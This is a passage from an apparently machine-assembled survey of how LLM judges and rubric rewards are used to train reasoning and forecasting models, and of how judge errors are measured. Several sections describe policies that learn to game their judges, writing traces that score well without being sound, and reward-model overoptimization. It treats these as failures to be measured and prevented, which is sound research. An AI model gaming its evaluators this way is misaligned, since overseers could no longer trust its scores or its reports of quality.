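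In 2025 the trained policy returned 47.9% on S&P 500 shares, compared with 12.9% for the untrained model and 19.3% for holding the market. Four ablations (repeat experiments with one part removed) took out the price data, the news, the factor descriptions or all reinforcement learning, but none removed the judge alone. Giving the policy only the factors' formulas, without the descriptions, lowered the return to 40.5%, which suggests that the meaning of the factors mattered.

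In a separate training run without the judge, the policy went from choosing about ten factors to choosing about two. Jiang and colleagues call this degenerate, but they did not test the resulting policy on the market and do not claim that the judge improves returns. The run is evidence that the judge changes what the policy learns. Whether that change is beneficial is unknown, because two well-chosen factors could in principle do better than ten.

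### Measuring the help a trace gives

A judge that scores traces for consistency can approve one that is clear and coherent but useless. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) address this in *Correct Is Not Enough* with TraceLift, which measures a trace's effect on a second model. The model being trained writes only the reasoning. The second model, whose weights are frozen, reads the problem and the trace and writes the answer, and a program checks it. The experiments cover mathematics and programming, so the check takes seconds rather than months.

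A separate reward model rates the trace. It sees the problem and the reasoning but not the answer or whether the answer was correct. Han and colleagues trained it on 6,000 problems, each with a sound trace and several copies containing planted faults, such as a missing case or a confusion of units. The frozen model then attempts the problem three times with the trace and three times without it. The difference in its success rate is the uplift, u. With V equal to 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the rating,

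reward = 0.5V + 0.5qu

Suppose the frozen model solves a problem in one of three attempts without a trace and in every attempt with one, so the uplift u is 0.67. If the final answer is correct, a trace rated 0.9 gets a reward of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and a trace rated 0.3 gets 0.6. The uplift is similar to the likelihood gain, with success rates in place of log-probabilities. But the policy gets no reward for quality when the frozen model would have solved the problem anyway.

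Multiplying the two terms also recreates the problem that *Trade-R1* found with r × s. If a trace lowers the success rate from three in three to one in three, a rating of 0.9 reduces the policy's reward by 0.3, while a rating of 0.3 reduces it by 0.1. One argument for this is that a convincing trace that misleads its reader does more harm than an obviously bad one. But among harmful traces, the worse-written ones still receive higher rewards.

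Han and colleagues tested the parts of the reward on programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Reward | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 50.5% |
| Correct answer only (V) | 52.3% |
| Correct answer and rating (0.5V + 0.5q) | 51.6% |
| Rating times uplift only (qu) | 52.7% |
| Full reward (0.5V + 0.5qu) | 54.9% |

Adding the rating without the uplift did slightly worse than rewarding correct answers alone. This is a warning about rubrics in general, because traces can improve by a reward model's standard without becoming more useful. Adding the uplift raised the result by 3.3 points. The experiment did not test a reward with the uplift but without the rating, so it does not show whether the reward model contributed anything to the full version.

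It may have contributed little. If the reward left out the rating, the success rate without a trace would cancel in GRPO, like the baseline of the likelihood gain. The uplift would then amount to three more checks on whether the trace leads to a correct answer, and extra checks could help simply by reducing noise. However, using five attempts instead of three should reduce noise further, yet it lowered the score to 53.2%, which counts against this explanation. A single attempt gave 53.8%. Differences of this size between similar settings suggest that a gain of two or three points on these tasks needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

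Late in training, TraceLift's traces averaged 136 tokens, compared with 166 for the policy rewarded only for correct answers, so the gains did not come from writing more. The improvement also appeared in mathematics, where the policy still did better when it wrote the final answers itself, so the traces had not become useful only to the frozen model.

Applying TraceLift to the merger forecast would be harder. The frozen model could give a probability with and without the trace, but there would be only one outcome to check it against, and a careful trace that favored the wrong outcome would have negative uplift. *RLHS* (2025) collects ratings after simulated consequences, which might avoid waiting for the real outcome. For the merger, a simulator might describe an investor who bought shares because of the 70% forecast and lost money when the regulator refused. A rater who saw this would know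 more than Alpha-R1's judge. Researchers could also simulate the same decision many times, with approval in some versions and refusal in others, to average out luck. But the ratings would depend on how realistic the simulator was. If simulated regulators approved mergers too often, raters would learn to prefer overconfident forecasts, and running more simulations would not correct the error.

### Searching for a rubric that agrees with outcomes

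UniPat's system Echo uses outcomes to select the judge's criteria, whereas researchers chose the criteria in advance for the judges described so far. According to Machine Heart's *Echo*, an article on the system, language models propose rubrics for scoring reasoning from 1 to 5 on points such as how well it weighs early signs and outside events. The system ranks forecasting models by these scores and compares that ranking with one based on their actual forecasting performance. It then revises the rubric to increase the agreement, measured by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The system searches for a rubric separately in each field.

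UniPat says the method addresses two problems with training on past events: models can find the answers online, and single outcomes are noisy. The method is plausible, but ranking models is a weak test of a rubric for scoring traces. UniPat's leaderboard has 12 models. If the search ranks only those 12, the best of 100 rubrics with no real connection to accuracy would typically reach a correlation of about 0.7 by chance. The rubric would need to be tested on models not used in the search.

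Even if rubric scores correlate with forecast accuracy across models, they may not within one model. A large model might name more causes than a small one and also forecast better because it knows more. Training the small model to name more causes would then raise its rubric score without giving it the missing knowledge. In human tournaments, written explanations correlate only weakly with the accuracy of single forecasts, which suggests that the connection can be weak for individual traces too.

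The broader objection is that a rubric rewards the policy for features that accompanied accurate forecasts in the past, not for accuracy itself. Those features were measured in text from models that had not yet been trained to score well on the rubric. During that training, the policy may learn to produce the features without the accuracy. *FutureWorld* avoids this problem by rewarding the outcome directly. A company using Echo's method could reduce the risk by repeating the search on traces from the policy as training proceeds, and by stopping training when the rubric score and the forecasts no longer improve together.

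UniPat's evidence that the method works comes from the company itself, and no outside auditor has confirmed it. In March 2026 UniPat reported that its model EchoZ-1.0 led the company's leaderboard with an Elo rating of 1034.2, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1032.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1017.2. Elo ratings predict how often one competitor beats another. On the usual chess scale, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of comparisons, which is practically a tie. UniPat also says that the model stayed first under nine settings of the rating formula and that the company has published the forecasts and results, so others could check the ranking.

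The company also claims that EchoZ had better Brier scores than Polymarket's human traders on 63.2% of political questions and 59.3% of forecasts made more than a week ahead. A high win rate does not establish that its forecasts are better overall, because an overconfident forecaster can win on most questions and still have a worse average score, as in the earlier comparison of estimates of 70% and 95%. The figures also do not isolate the effect of the rubric, because EchoZ uses newly generated questions and a system that divides a forecast among several agents, either of which could explain the results.

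### Rubric rewards without any outcome

Chai and colleagues wrote their rubric by hand and tested the trained models on real events. Their policy, based on the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6, searches the web for evidence. In the standard set-up, called ReAct, everything the policy reads and writes stays in one growing text. Chai and colleagues add a tool that lets the policy stop after a line of inquiry and write a belief state, a structured note with its current probabilities and reasons, the evidence, a summary of past searches and a list of what to look for next. The software then deletes the raw search results, leaving the policy with only the question and the note.

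Each belief state ends a segment, which a judge, GLM-5.2, scores separately. The judge reads the segment's searches and reasoning and the belief state inherited from the previous segment. The rubric covers five subjects:

- whether the searches target what matters
- how the policy treats its sources
- whether it separates facts from assumptions
- whether the evidence justifies each change in probability
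- whether the belief state is an accurate record

Each subject has three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and the segment's reward is the share of points earned, so 20 of the 30 points gives a reward of 0.67. If the segment contains a fabricated fact, a distorted belief state, a mistaken date for the event, leaked information about the outcome or an invalid probability, the reward is −1 regardless of the points. In the merger example, an invented source would cancel all the credit for good writing, which *Trade-R1*'s average does not ensure.

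Chai and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate 4,730 acceptable segments, then trained it with the rubric reward on 680 questions. They tried GRPO and PPO, an older method that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average. The table gives Brier scores on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, and 126 from Polymarket. The Polymarket scores for the two trained ReAct models are calculated from their reported differences from the market's score.

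| Set-up | Training | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | None | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| ReAct | Rubric, PPO | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| ReAct | Rubric, GRPO | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Belief states | None | – | 0.193 |
| Belief states | Imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Belief states | Imitation, then rubric, PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| Belief states | Imitation, then rubric, GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Market price | – | – | 0.134 |

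These results are the strongest evidence in this group of experiments for using a judge as a source of reward, because the test uses real outcomes, which the training judge cannot influence. The rubric reward never used an outcome, yet forecasts improved in most comparisons. The largest gain was on ForecastBench, where PPO lowered the score from 0.192 to 0.151. If the difference between two models on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, that gain is about four standard errors, though it would be less certain if the questions are related.

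The Polymarket results are less convincing. Of the improvement from 0.221 to 0.147, belief states account for 0.028 without any training, imitation for 0.031, and the rubric reward for 0.015, which is just over one standard error under the same assumption. PPO did better than GRPO with belief states, but in the ReAct set-up PPO made the Polymarket forecasts worse and GRPO greatly improved them. The judge gave each ReAct run a single score, and Chai and colleagues think that scoring each segment made the feedback more useful. They may be right, but the ReAct models also skipped the imitation stage, so either or both could explain the difference.

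No version was trained on outcomes. Chai and colleagues argue that outcome rewards are too slow and noisy, but the experiments with scoring formulas also improved forecasts. Only a run with the same questions, model and tools could show which reward works better. A run that combined the two would also be useful, since the rubric could guide individual segments and the Brier score could reward an accurate final probability.

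Chai and colleagues also offer a proof that scoring segments reduces noise. If the judge's score for a segment equals the change in expected final reward, given everything the policy has done so far, training on the scores gives the same average update as training on the final reward, with less variance. For a search that raises the expected final reward from 0.60 to 0.65, that score would be 0.05. The actual rubric might give the segment 0.8 because the search was sensible and the sources reliable, and it could give the same score to a search that changed nothing. An extension of the proof allows for small errors in the scores, but Chai and colleagues do not measure how large the rubric's errors are, and nothing in the training ties the rubric's scores to expected accuracy.

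After PPO training, all 26 Polymarket forecasts with more than 90% confidence were correct, but forecasts with a true success rate of 95% would produce such a run about one time in four. The average reasoning length also grew, from 32,700 tokens to 38,000 with PPO and 41,200 with GRPO. Longer reasoning may have improved the forecasts, or the judge may have scored longer traces higher. Chai and colleagues could test whether errors became rarer or only harder for GLM-5.2 to detect by repeating their hand check for errors on their own models before and after the rubric training.

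## Tests of evaluators apart from training

When researchers check forecasting runs by hand, as Chai and colleagues did, they measure the judge against people. They need a standard like this because they use judges where no answer key exists, so they have no key for grading the judge either. They have five substitutes for a key, but none measures exactly whether a judge can tell sound reasoning from unsound.

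| Standard | What the researcher does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ratings | Compares the judge's ratings with those of specialists | Errors that the specialists share with the judge |
| Planted flaws | Adds known errors to sound traces and counts how many the judge catches | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
| Agreement between judges | Gives the same traces to several judges | Errors that the judges have in common |
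| Stability under rewording | Changes the wording or order but not the content | Ratings that are consistently wrong |
| Unseen outcomes | Checks whether highly rated traces led to better results | Sound reasoning with bad luck, and the reverse |

### Expert ratings

*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with human annotators on reasoning traces for mathematics problems. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached a correlation of 0.64 with the annotators, so its ratings account for about 41% of the variation in theirs. Disagreement among the annotators may explain part of the rest. The setting was favourable because each of the 150 problems comes with a short list of statements that a correct solution must establish, and the judge can check the steps against it. Nobody could write such a list for a merger forecast at the time the forecast is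 made.

Zheng and colleagues then had Gemini 3 Pro label the steps of about 33,000 other traces and trained a smaller verifier on the labels. Any systematic errors in the labels could pass to the verifier.

A single correlation also doesn't show where a judge goes wrong. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* compares an expert's ratings of critiques with those of a judge, Qwen 3.6-27B, which rated them from 0 to 1. The critiques responded to arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. When the expert rated a critique 0.1 or lower, the judge behaved differently depending on who had written it.

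| Critiques rated 0.1 or lower by the expert | Number | Judge's average | Rated 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by language models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% |

The judge was therefore least reliable on text from language models, the only kind it would evaluate during policy training. The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers had used other judges to filter the model-written critiques for the dataset, which probably favoured critiques that judges overrate.

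Fine-tuning on a few hundred expert ratings improved the judge considerably. It then rated none of these 100 critiques 0.9 or higher, and its ranking of critiques moved closer to the expert's, closing about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger judge. With longer training on one split of the data, the ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.053. But the expert's ratings are the only standard here. If an expert in philosophy prefers a certain style of argument, the judge will learn that preference, and researchers will have no later outcome that could reveal the mistake. In forecasting, they can at least compare the experts' ratings with what happened.

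### Planted flaws

A researcher can test a judge by planting errors herself instead of relying on opinion. She takes traces she trusts and makes copies with one change in each, such as an invented source, a deadline moved by a month or a sum that no longer adds up. The share of altered copies the judge accepts estimates its false acceptance rate, and the share of originals it rejects estimates its false rejection rate. She needs both rates because a judge that rejects every trace would also catch every planted error. Han and colleagues planted faults in a similar way to train the reward model in TraceLift.

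If the judge accepts 20 of 100 altered copies, the 95% interval for its false acceptance rate runs from about 12% to 28%, accounting only for sampling error. The rate may be higher for flaws that arise naturally, because a planted flaw is often a local mistake in an otherwise consistent text. If the researcher changes June to July in one paragraph, the judge can catch the contradiction without knowing the deadline. A policy that misread the deadline would write July throughout, leaving no contradiction to catch.

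Testing for omissions requires a different kind of edit. The careless product forecast left out the company's record of delays, and that omission would matter even if every sentence in the forecast were true. A researcher can imitate this by deleting the relevant paragraph from a good trace, although someone must first decide which paragraphs a good trace needs.

### Agreement and stability

Agreement between judges is easy to measure, but when judges make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Nine leading judges often made the same mistakes in a study that Gupta and Joshi cite.

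A judge's verdict can also change with the order of the two responses it compares. *J4R* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 judges on pairs of responses in both orders. The judges were much less consistent on a benchmark of difficult reasoning than on three easier benchmarks, which suggests that they were often guessing.

Researchers who measure only accuracy can miss position bias. Suppose a judge recognises the better response in half of the pairs and picks the first response in the rest. Its accuracy is 75%, because the first response is the better one about half the time, but it chooses the same response after a swap in only 50% of pairs. A second judge that recognises the better response in the same pairs and guesses at random in the rest is also 75% accurate, but it chooses the same response in 75% of pairs. Xu and colleagues trained a judge on both orders together, comparing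 its rewards across them, and report better consistency and accuracy. For a judge that rates one trace at a time, researchers can instead vary the order of the criteria or the evidence.

Rewording tests check for a different weakness, sensitivity to phrasing. In the experiment on conceptual reasoning, the judge's ratings hardly changed when the researchers had the critiques rewritten. The ratings were already stable before fine-tuning, when the judge gave nearly worthless model-written critiques an average of 0.72, so stable ratings can be badly wrong. The test was still useful after fine-tuning because it showed that the improvement survived the rewriting and did not come from memorised phrases.

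Paraphrasing may be too mild a test. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed the wording, spelling and layout of benchmark questions without changing the correct answers. A single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst result under changes such as typos and extra spaces averaged 6.5 points below its normal score, compared with 0.4 points under paraphrasing. The models were answering questions, not judging, so the figures don't apply directly to judges, but they suggest that judges should be tested with typos and altered layouts as well as paraphrases before anyone calls them stable.

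Ratings on several criteria in a rubric may also carry less information than the same number of independent ratings. Suppose a judge rates a trace on five criteria and every pair of ratings has a correlation of 0.9. By the formula used earlier for related questions, the five ratings carry as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent ones. Good traces may be good in every respect, or the judge may form one overall impression and repeat it five times. Planted flaws can help distinguish these explanations. If an altered date lowers the ratings for both accuracy and clarity, the judge is probably not applying its criteria separately.

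### Predicting outcomes the judge has not seen

Later outcomes provide a standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents that handle customer-service requests or shop online. A program checks afterwards whether the agent completed the task. The judge reads the record of the agent's work but not the result of this check.

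RubricForge, a system by Quinn and colleagues, compares the judge's verdicts on past runs with the true results and rewrites the rubric to improve agreement. Only the text of the rubric changes, so people can read and edit it. After the search, Quinn and colleagues froze the rubric and compared it with a generic rubric on different tasks. Echo also searches for rubrics, but it compares rankings of whole models rather than verdicts on single runs.

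On the customer-service tasks, the generic rubric accepted 17.3% of failed runs and the new rubric accepted 11.5%. That is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. The percentages fit nine and six false acceptances out of 52 failures. The rubrics disagreed on only three runs, and all three disagreements favoured the new one. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all three would favour the same rubric a quarter of the time.

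In the shopping results, the new rubric ranked the runs slightly better than the generic rubric, with a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.37, but the generic rubric's scores were slightly closer to the true ones.

Quinn and colleagues argue that false acceptance matters most because it can put a faulty agent into service, while false rejection only leads to another attempt. That is reasonable when deciding whether to release an agent, but in training, false rejection can also steer the policy away from good work.

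This kind of test is much harder with forecasts, because the outcome doesn't establish whether the reasoning was sound. Suppose half of all traces are sound, and that 70% of sound traces and 60% of unsound ones lead to the correct prediction. The traces a perfect judge accepts would then be correct only ten percentage points more often than those it rejects. Detecting that gap at two standard errors takes about 180 independent questions in each group. If the judge accepts 20% of unsound traces and rejects 10% of sound ones, the gap shrinks to seven points and the number rises to about 360, so a smaller test could easily fail to detect that a judge is good.

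### When a judge prefers the worse decisions

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) compared a judge's scores with the quality of the decisions it was scoring. At four points in a course, several systems recommended one of four kinds of help or no action for each of 800 university students. A fixed rule supplied the reference decision. GPT-4o with document retrieval matched the rule in about 65% of cases, and GPT-4o with access to a database in about 56%, but the judge gave the database system the higher score, 0.818 compared with 0.743.

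The judge scored five systems, and its mistake was therefore to rank the worst above the second worst. Atkinson also calls the database system the judge's favourite among the baselines that used language models, but a third such baseline has a higher score in the main table. In that table, the three systems with the best decisions also have the three highest scores, which counts against the claim that the judge ignores decision quality.

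The table lists the third system's accuracy on day 56 as 89.8%, but the paper also reports that this system recommended help for 73.5% of students when the rule called for help for 29.9%. With that difference, its accuracy could be at most about 56%. How well the judge did overall depends on which figures are right.

A more informative comparison is between two systems that made identical decisions and differed only in which language model wrote the explanation. The judge scored one at 0.849 and the other at 0.918. The explanation alone changed the score by 0.069, almost as much as the 0.075 that separated the two systems in the reversed ranking. The judge favoured the same explanation in both sets of figures in the paper.

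Atkinson works for the company whose method made the best decisions in the study, and he also defined the rule. The rule consists mostly of cut-offs for marks, activity and late work. Matching it does not prove that a system's advice would help students.

### Outcome bias and hindsight bias in people

Psychologists distinguish outcome bias, which changes how good a decision seems to have been, from hindsight bias, which changes how likely an event seems to have been.

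Fischhoff described hindsight bias in 1975. In the usual experiments, as Yang, Schemanske and Searle describe them in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people read about a situation with several possible outcomes and estimate the probability of each. They then learn which one occurred and estimate the probabilities again. People show the bias when they raise their estimate for the outcome that occurred and lower their estimates for the others.

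In studies of outcome bias, people rate the quality of a decision whose result depends partly on chance, learn the result and rate the decision again. Baron and Hershey (1988) found the bias in judgements of medical decisions and gambles. The researchers keep the probabilities the same throughout, and in some studies they state them. People therefore learn nothing new from the result about the risks the decision-maker faced, so a lower rating after a bad result is a bias.

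Yang and colleagues looked for outcome bias in people's trust in a machine. Seventy-five adults studied 150 pictures and then tried to recognise some of them in 40 trials. In each trial they chose between two pictures, received advice from an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. After learning whether their final choice was correct, they rated their trust in the aid.

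When the aid gave wrong advice, people lost more trust in it if their final answer was also wrong than if they ignored the advice and answered correctly, though the advice was equally wrong in both cases. The researchers did not assign these outcomes, which depended on what participants remembered and whether they took the advice. People who followed bad advice may therefore have differed in other ways from those who resisted it.

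With forecasts, the two biases would affect different numbers. After the merger fails, a judge with hindsight bias would say the January evidence supported a probability well below 70%, while one with outcome bias would give the trace a lower quality rating. A judge can have either bias without the other, so a test should collect both numbers.

### A blinded check

Researchers can test a judge for both biases by having it rate the same trace in three separate conversations. They tell it the true outcome in one, a false outcome in another and no outcome in the third. Everything else in the prompt stays the same, including an instruction to judge the trace only on the information available in January.

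The test needs a false outcome as well as the true one. If researchers used only true outcomes, traces that forecast correctly would probably get higher ratings partly because they contain better reasoning. Showing the judge the same trace with each outcome keeps the reasoning constant. Comparing those ratings with one given without an outcome shows whether the judge rewards good luck, punishes bad luck or does both.

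Suppose the judge rates the merger trace 0.80 without an outcome, 0.84 when told that the regulator approved the merger, and 0.60 when told that it did not. Of the 0.24 gap between the last two ratings, 0.20 comes from penalizing bad luck. One trace is weak evidence because ratings vary between runs. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.2 across traces, a test with 100 traces estimates the average gap to within about 0.04.

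If the rating is meant as the probability that the reasoning is sound, it can reasonably depend somewhat on the outcome. Take a judge that is 80% sure a trace is sound, and suppose again that 70% of sound traces and 60% of unsound ones end in correct forecasts. By Bayes' rule, a correct forecast should raise the judge's confidence to 82% and an incorrect one should lower it to 75%. A gap of about 0.07 would then be reasonable, but the gap in the earlier example is more than three times as large. If the judge is told to ignore the outcome, even the smaller gap is an error.

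The test fails if the judge already knows what happened. In Chi and colleagues' WorldReasoner benchmark, GPT-5.4 had no evidence to consult and answered 69.2% of all questions correctly, but only 52.7% of those that opened after its training data ended. The difference gives an idea of how much models can remember. A judge that remembers the outcome is not blind to it even when told nothing, and it may recognise the false outcome as false. Researchers should therefore use events that came after the judge's training and choose false outcomes that were plausible at the time.

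The judge studies do not show whether language models have these biases. RubricForge never shows its judge the result, while Gemini 3 Pro always had the correct answer when it labelled traces for Zheng and colleagues' smaller verifier. A test would need the same judge to rate the same traces with and without the result. In mathematics, seeing the correct answer also helps a judge find mistakes, which could outweigh the bias, but the outcome of a forecast helps much less.

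### WorldReasoner and the events that proved important

WorldReasoner uses two language-model agents to reconstruct the events behind each of its 345 resolved questions, which come from news reports and Polymarket. The first agent collects articles and writes an explanation of the outcome. The second turns the explanation into a graph of dated events, with arrows from causes to effects. The second agent also rates each event from 0 to 1 on how strongly it pushed towards or against the outcome, and rates its own confidence on the same scale. The five events with the highest product of the two ratings become the key events. An event with a strength of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.72, so it ranks above a possibly decisive event with a strength of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.6, which scores 0.60.

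A forecasting system receives a date before the outcome and can search only articles published before that date. Chi and colleagues then score three things separately:

- the outcome, by whether the answer was right and how good the probability was
- the evidence, by the share of its sources that also appear in the collection made after the event
- the reasoning, by the share of the five key events that its own graph contains

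The table gives averages over six models, excluding questions that a model might have known from training.

| Setting | Right answers | Matching sources | Key events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 58.7% | – | – |
| Causal graph, no search | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Search and causal graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| Search and causal graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
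| Live web access and causal graph | 88.8% | – | 10.5% |

Search improved the answers, but building a graph did not. When both were used, correct forecasts had a higher share of matching sources than incorrect ones (62.6% compared with 48.0%) and contained slightly more key events (10.8% compared with 8.0%). For DeepSeek V4 Flash, however, incorrect forecasts had slightly more matching sources, although the samples for single models are small.

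The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reasoning score measures foresight. Systems with live web access could search for reports of what had already happened, and they answered 88.8% of questions correctly but named only 10.5% of the key events. Strict matching explains part of this gap, since a method that recognises paraphrases raised the reasoning score from 9.8% to 14.2% for systems with search and a graph, and by a similar amount for those with live access. Most of the gap between accuracy and reasoning score remains, so a system can apparently answer correctly while giving a different account of the causes from the reference graph.

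The reference graphs also contain errors, so a forecaster could lose points for failing to name an event that did not happen. Chi and colleagues paid people to check 492 events. The checkers accepted 336 (68.3%), rejected 113 and left 43 undecided. Of the rejected events, 60 did not match the cited source, 27 had the wrong date and 26 appeared to be fabricated.

These three groups add up to all 492 events, so the checkers rejected none as irrelevant to the outcome, although the instructions allowed them to. Every event may have mattered, but the checkers had to read the system's explanation of the outcome before they saw the events, and a plausible explanation makes most of its parts seem relevant. A relevance check by people who had not read the explanation would be more convincing.

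The construction rules may add to the problem because they require a detailed causal story even for an outcome that was close to a coin toss. A graph must have more than ten events, at least 20 sources and a chain of at least three steps leading to the outcome. If it falls short, the agent adds intermediate causes and tries again.

Suppose the regulator rejects the merger by three votes to two. The graph will probably emphasise the rival firm's objections. If one vote had gone the other way, it would probably emphasise past approvals. A January trace that discussed only the objections would then score well after a rejection and badly after an approval. Researchers could measure this effect by asking the agent to explain the outcome that did not happen and counting how many key events the two graphs share. If they share few, the reasoning score depends heavily on the result.

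Chi and colleagues offer a partial check based on market prices. In 75.3% of 81 Polymarket questions, the overall direction of the events in the graph matched the overall price movement. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because prices tend to move towards the outcome as it approaches and the graph is meant to explain that outcome. In a more demanding test of individual events, prices near an event moved in the predicted direction in 59.7% of 278 cases, which is better than chance.

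### Correcting a measured pass rate

Once researchers have estimates of false acceptance and false rejection, they can correct the share of traces that a judge passes. Let m be that measured share, a the false acceptance rate and b the false rejection rate. The earlier formula for expected reward, solved for the true share of sound traces s, gives

s = (m − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a judge that passes 20% of unsound traces and rejects 10% of sound ones passes 62% of all traces, the true share of sound traces is (0.62 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.60. In a set of 1,000 traces, the judge would pass 540 of the 600 sound ones and 80 of the 400 unsound ones, 620 in all.

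The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, but it can be much larger. If the judge passed only 30% of traces, the same error rates would give a true share of 14%. Any pass rate below 20% would give a negative share, which would suggest that the error rates are wrong for these traces, unless the sample is small enough for chance to explain it.

The corrected figure is less certain than the measured one. With 1,000 traces, a measured 62% has a 95% interval of about 3 points either way. Dividing by 0.70 widens it to about 4.3 points, even if the error rates are known exactly. If researchers estimated those rates from 100 unsound and 100 sound traces, the standard errors would be 4 and 3 points respectively, and the interval around 60% would widen to about 8 points either way, or 52% to 68%. Having the judge rate 20,000 traces instead of 1,000 would narrow it only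 to about 7 points, so researchers would gain more precision by finding more traces whose quality is known.

The table shows how the answer changes if each error rate is wrong by 5 points.

| False acceptance | False rejection | True share for a measured 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 59% |
| 15% | 15% | 67% |
| 25% | 5% | 53% |
| 25% | 15% | 62% |

These calculations assume that the test traces resemble the ones being measured. If researchers used planted flaws that are easier to catch than natural ones, the real false acceptance rate might be 30% instead of 20%. The true share would then be 53%, which is inside the wide interval but outside the narrow one.

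Error rates can also become outdated as models change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, all nine combinations of judge and training method were less accurate on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training. They had to pick the correct answer from a pair, so these figures do not translate directly into false acceptance and false rejection rates for traces.

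The traces of a policy in training may differ more from old test data than a new model's do, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. Suppose the measured pass rate rises from 62% to 69% during training. With the original error rates, the true share of sound traces has risen from 60% to 70%. But if the policy has learned to write unsound traces that the judge accepts, and false acceptance has doubled to 40%, the true share is (0.69 − 0.40)/0.50 = 58%. The seven-point rise could therefore reflect a ten-point improvement or a two-point decline. Distinguishing between them requires new error rates, measured against a standard that was not used in the reward.

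## Training experiments with known evaluator errors

A judge's error rates don't show what a policy will learn from the errors, so researchers train policies with evaluators whose mistakes they already know, either because they planted them or because they have a better standard for comparison. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) treats a large reward model's scores as correct and trains policies on rewards from smaller models that imitate it. With enough training, a policy's scores from the smaller model kept rising while its scores from the large model fell. Later experiments, most of which grade answers rather than reasoning traces, examine which errors a policy learns and whether it applies them to new questions.

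### Learning when to answer

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 training runs with two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The policies answered short factual questions from memory or abstained. An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and an abstention 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance of acceptance was above 50%. Each run consisted of 120 GRPO steps on 750 questions, then a test on about 750 new ones.

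The simplest grader was an answer key. Five language-model judges, each about the same size as the policies, were given the question and the policy's answer, but not the key, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. Two more graders were Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model, and Qwen3.5-9B, one of the five judges, with the correct answer added to its prompt.

Each judge also needs a cut, the probability above which it accepts an answer. On questions from the dataset PopQA, judges with a cut of 0.5 accepted 18–55% of wrong answers, and most policies trained with these judges rarely abstained. Yue and Vance therefore raised the cut until a judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained policy's answers. They also tried a key-matched cut, at which the judge accepts as many answers as the answer key marks correct.

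With a strict cutoff, even a judge that ranks answers perfectly will reject some correct ones. About 83% of Llama's answers to the PopQA questions were correct, so a judge that accepts 35% of all answers must reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83 = 58% of the correct ones. At this cutoff, the Qwen judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, although it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct.

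Two controls separate the effect of a judge's strictness from the effect of which answers it rejects. In the first, an answer key rejected correct answers at random, often enough that the policies trained with it abstained as much as those trained with a judge. In the second, the researchers copied a judge's rejections onto the training questions and trained without the judge, which let them change individual verdicts by hand.

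### Errors that stayed with one question

When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy often memorised it for that question, but the error had little effect on other questions. Judges rewarded wrong answers from policies trained on their rewards more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on training questions and 3 points on new ones. In a more controlled test, the grader rewarded a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a rule with no visible pattern. After training, it accepted 83–85% of its policies' wrong answers to training questions and 35–36% of their wrong answers to new questions, close to the 35% expected by chance.

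Correct verdicts on individual answers also hardly improve a policy's answers to new questions. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with its untrained version, which sampled 32 answers to every question and abstained on the questions where the fewest answers agreed. It abstained as often as the trained policy did. On a scale from 0 to 100, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline, those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 above it, and those whose judge saw the correct answer scored 1.0 above it. A further comparison found that these graders' knowledge corrected about one in a hundred answers to new questions. Yue and Vance's explanation is that a reward can only select among answers the policy already produces, and that the grader is unavailable when the policy answers a new question.

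Grader errors about the form of an answer did carry over to new questions. In all eight runs, policies trained with a grader that rewarded long wrong answers wrote longer answers to new questions. A policy can apply a preference for length to any question, unlike a wrong date, which is relevant to only one question.

### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

Doubts about a whole kind of question also spread. Yue and Vance wrote test questions about the capitals of 270 former states, such as Yugoslavia, and 65 present-day ones, and used none of them in training. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former-state capitals and all of the present-day ones.

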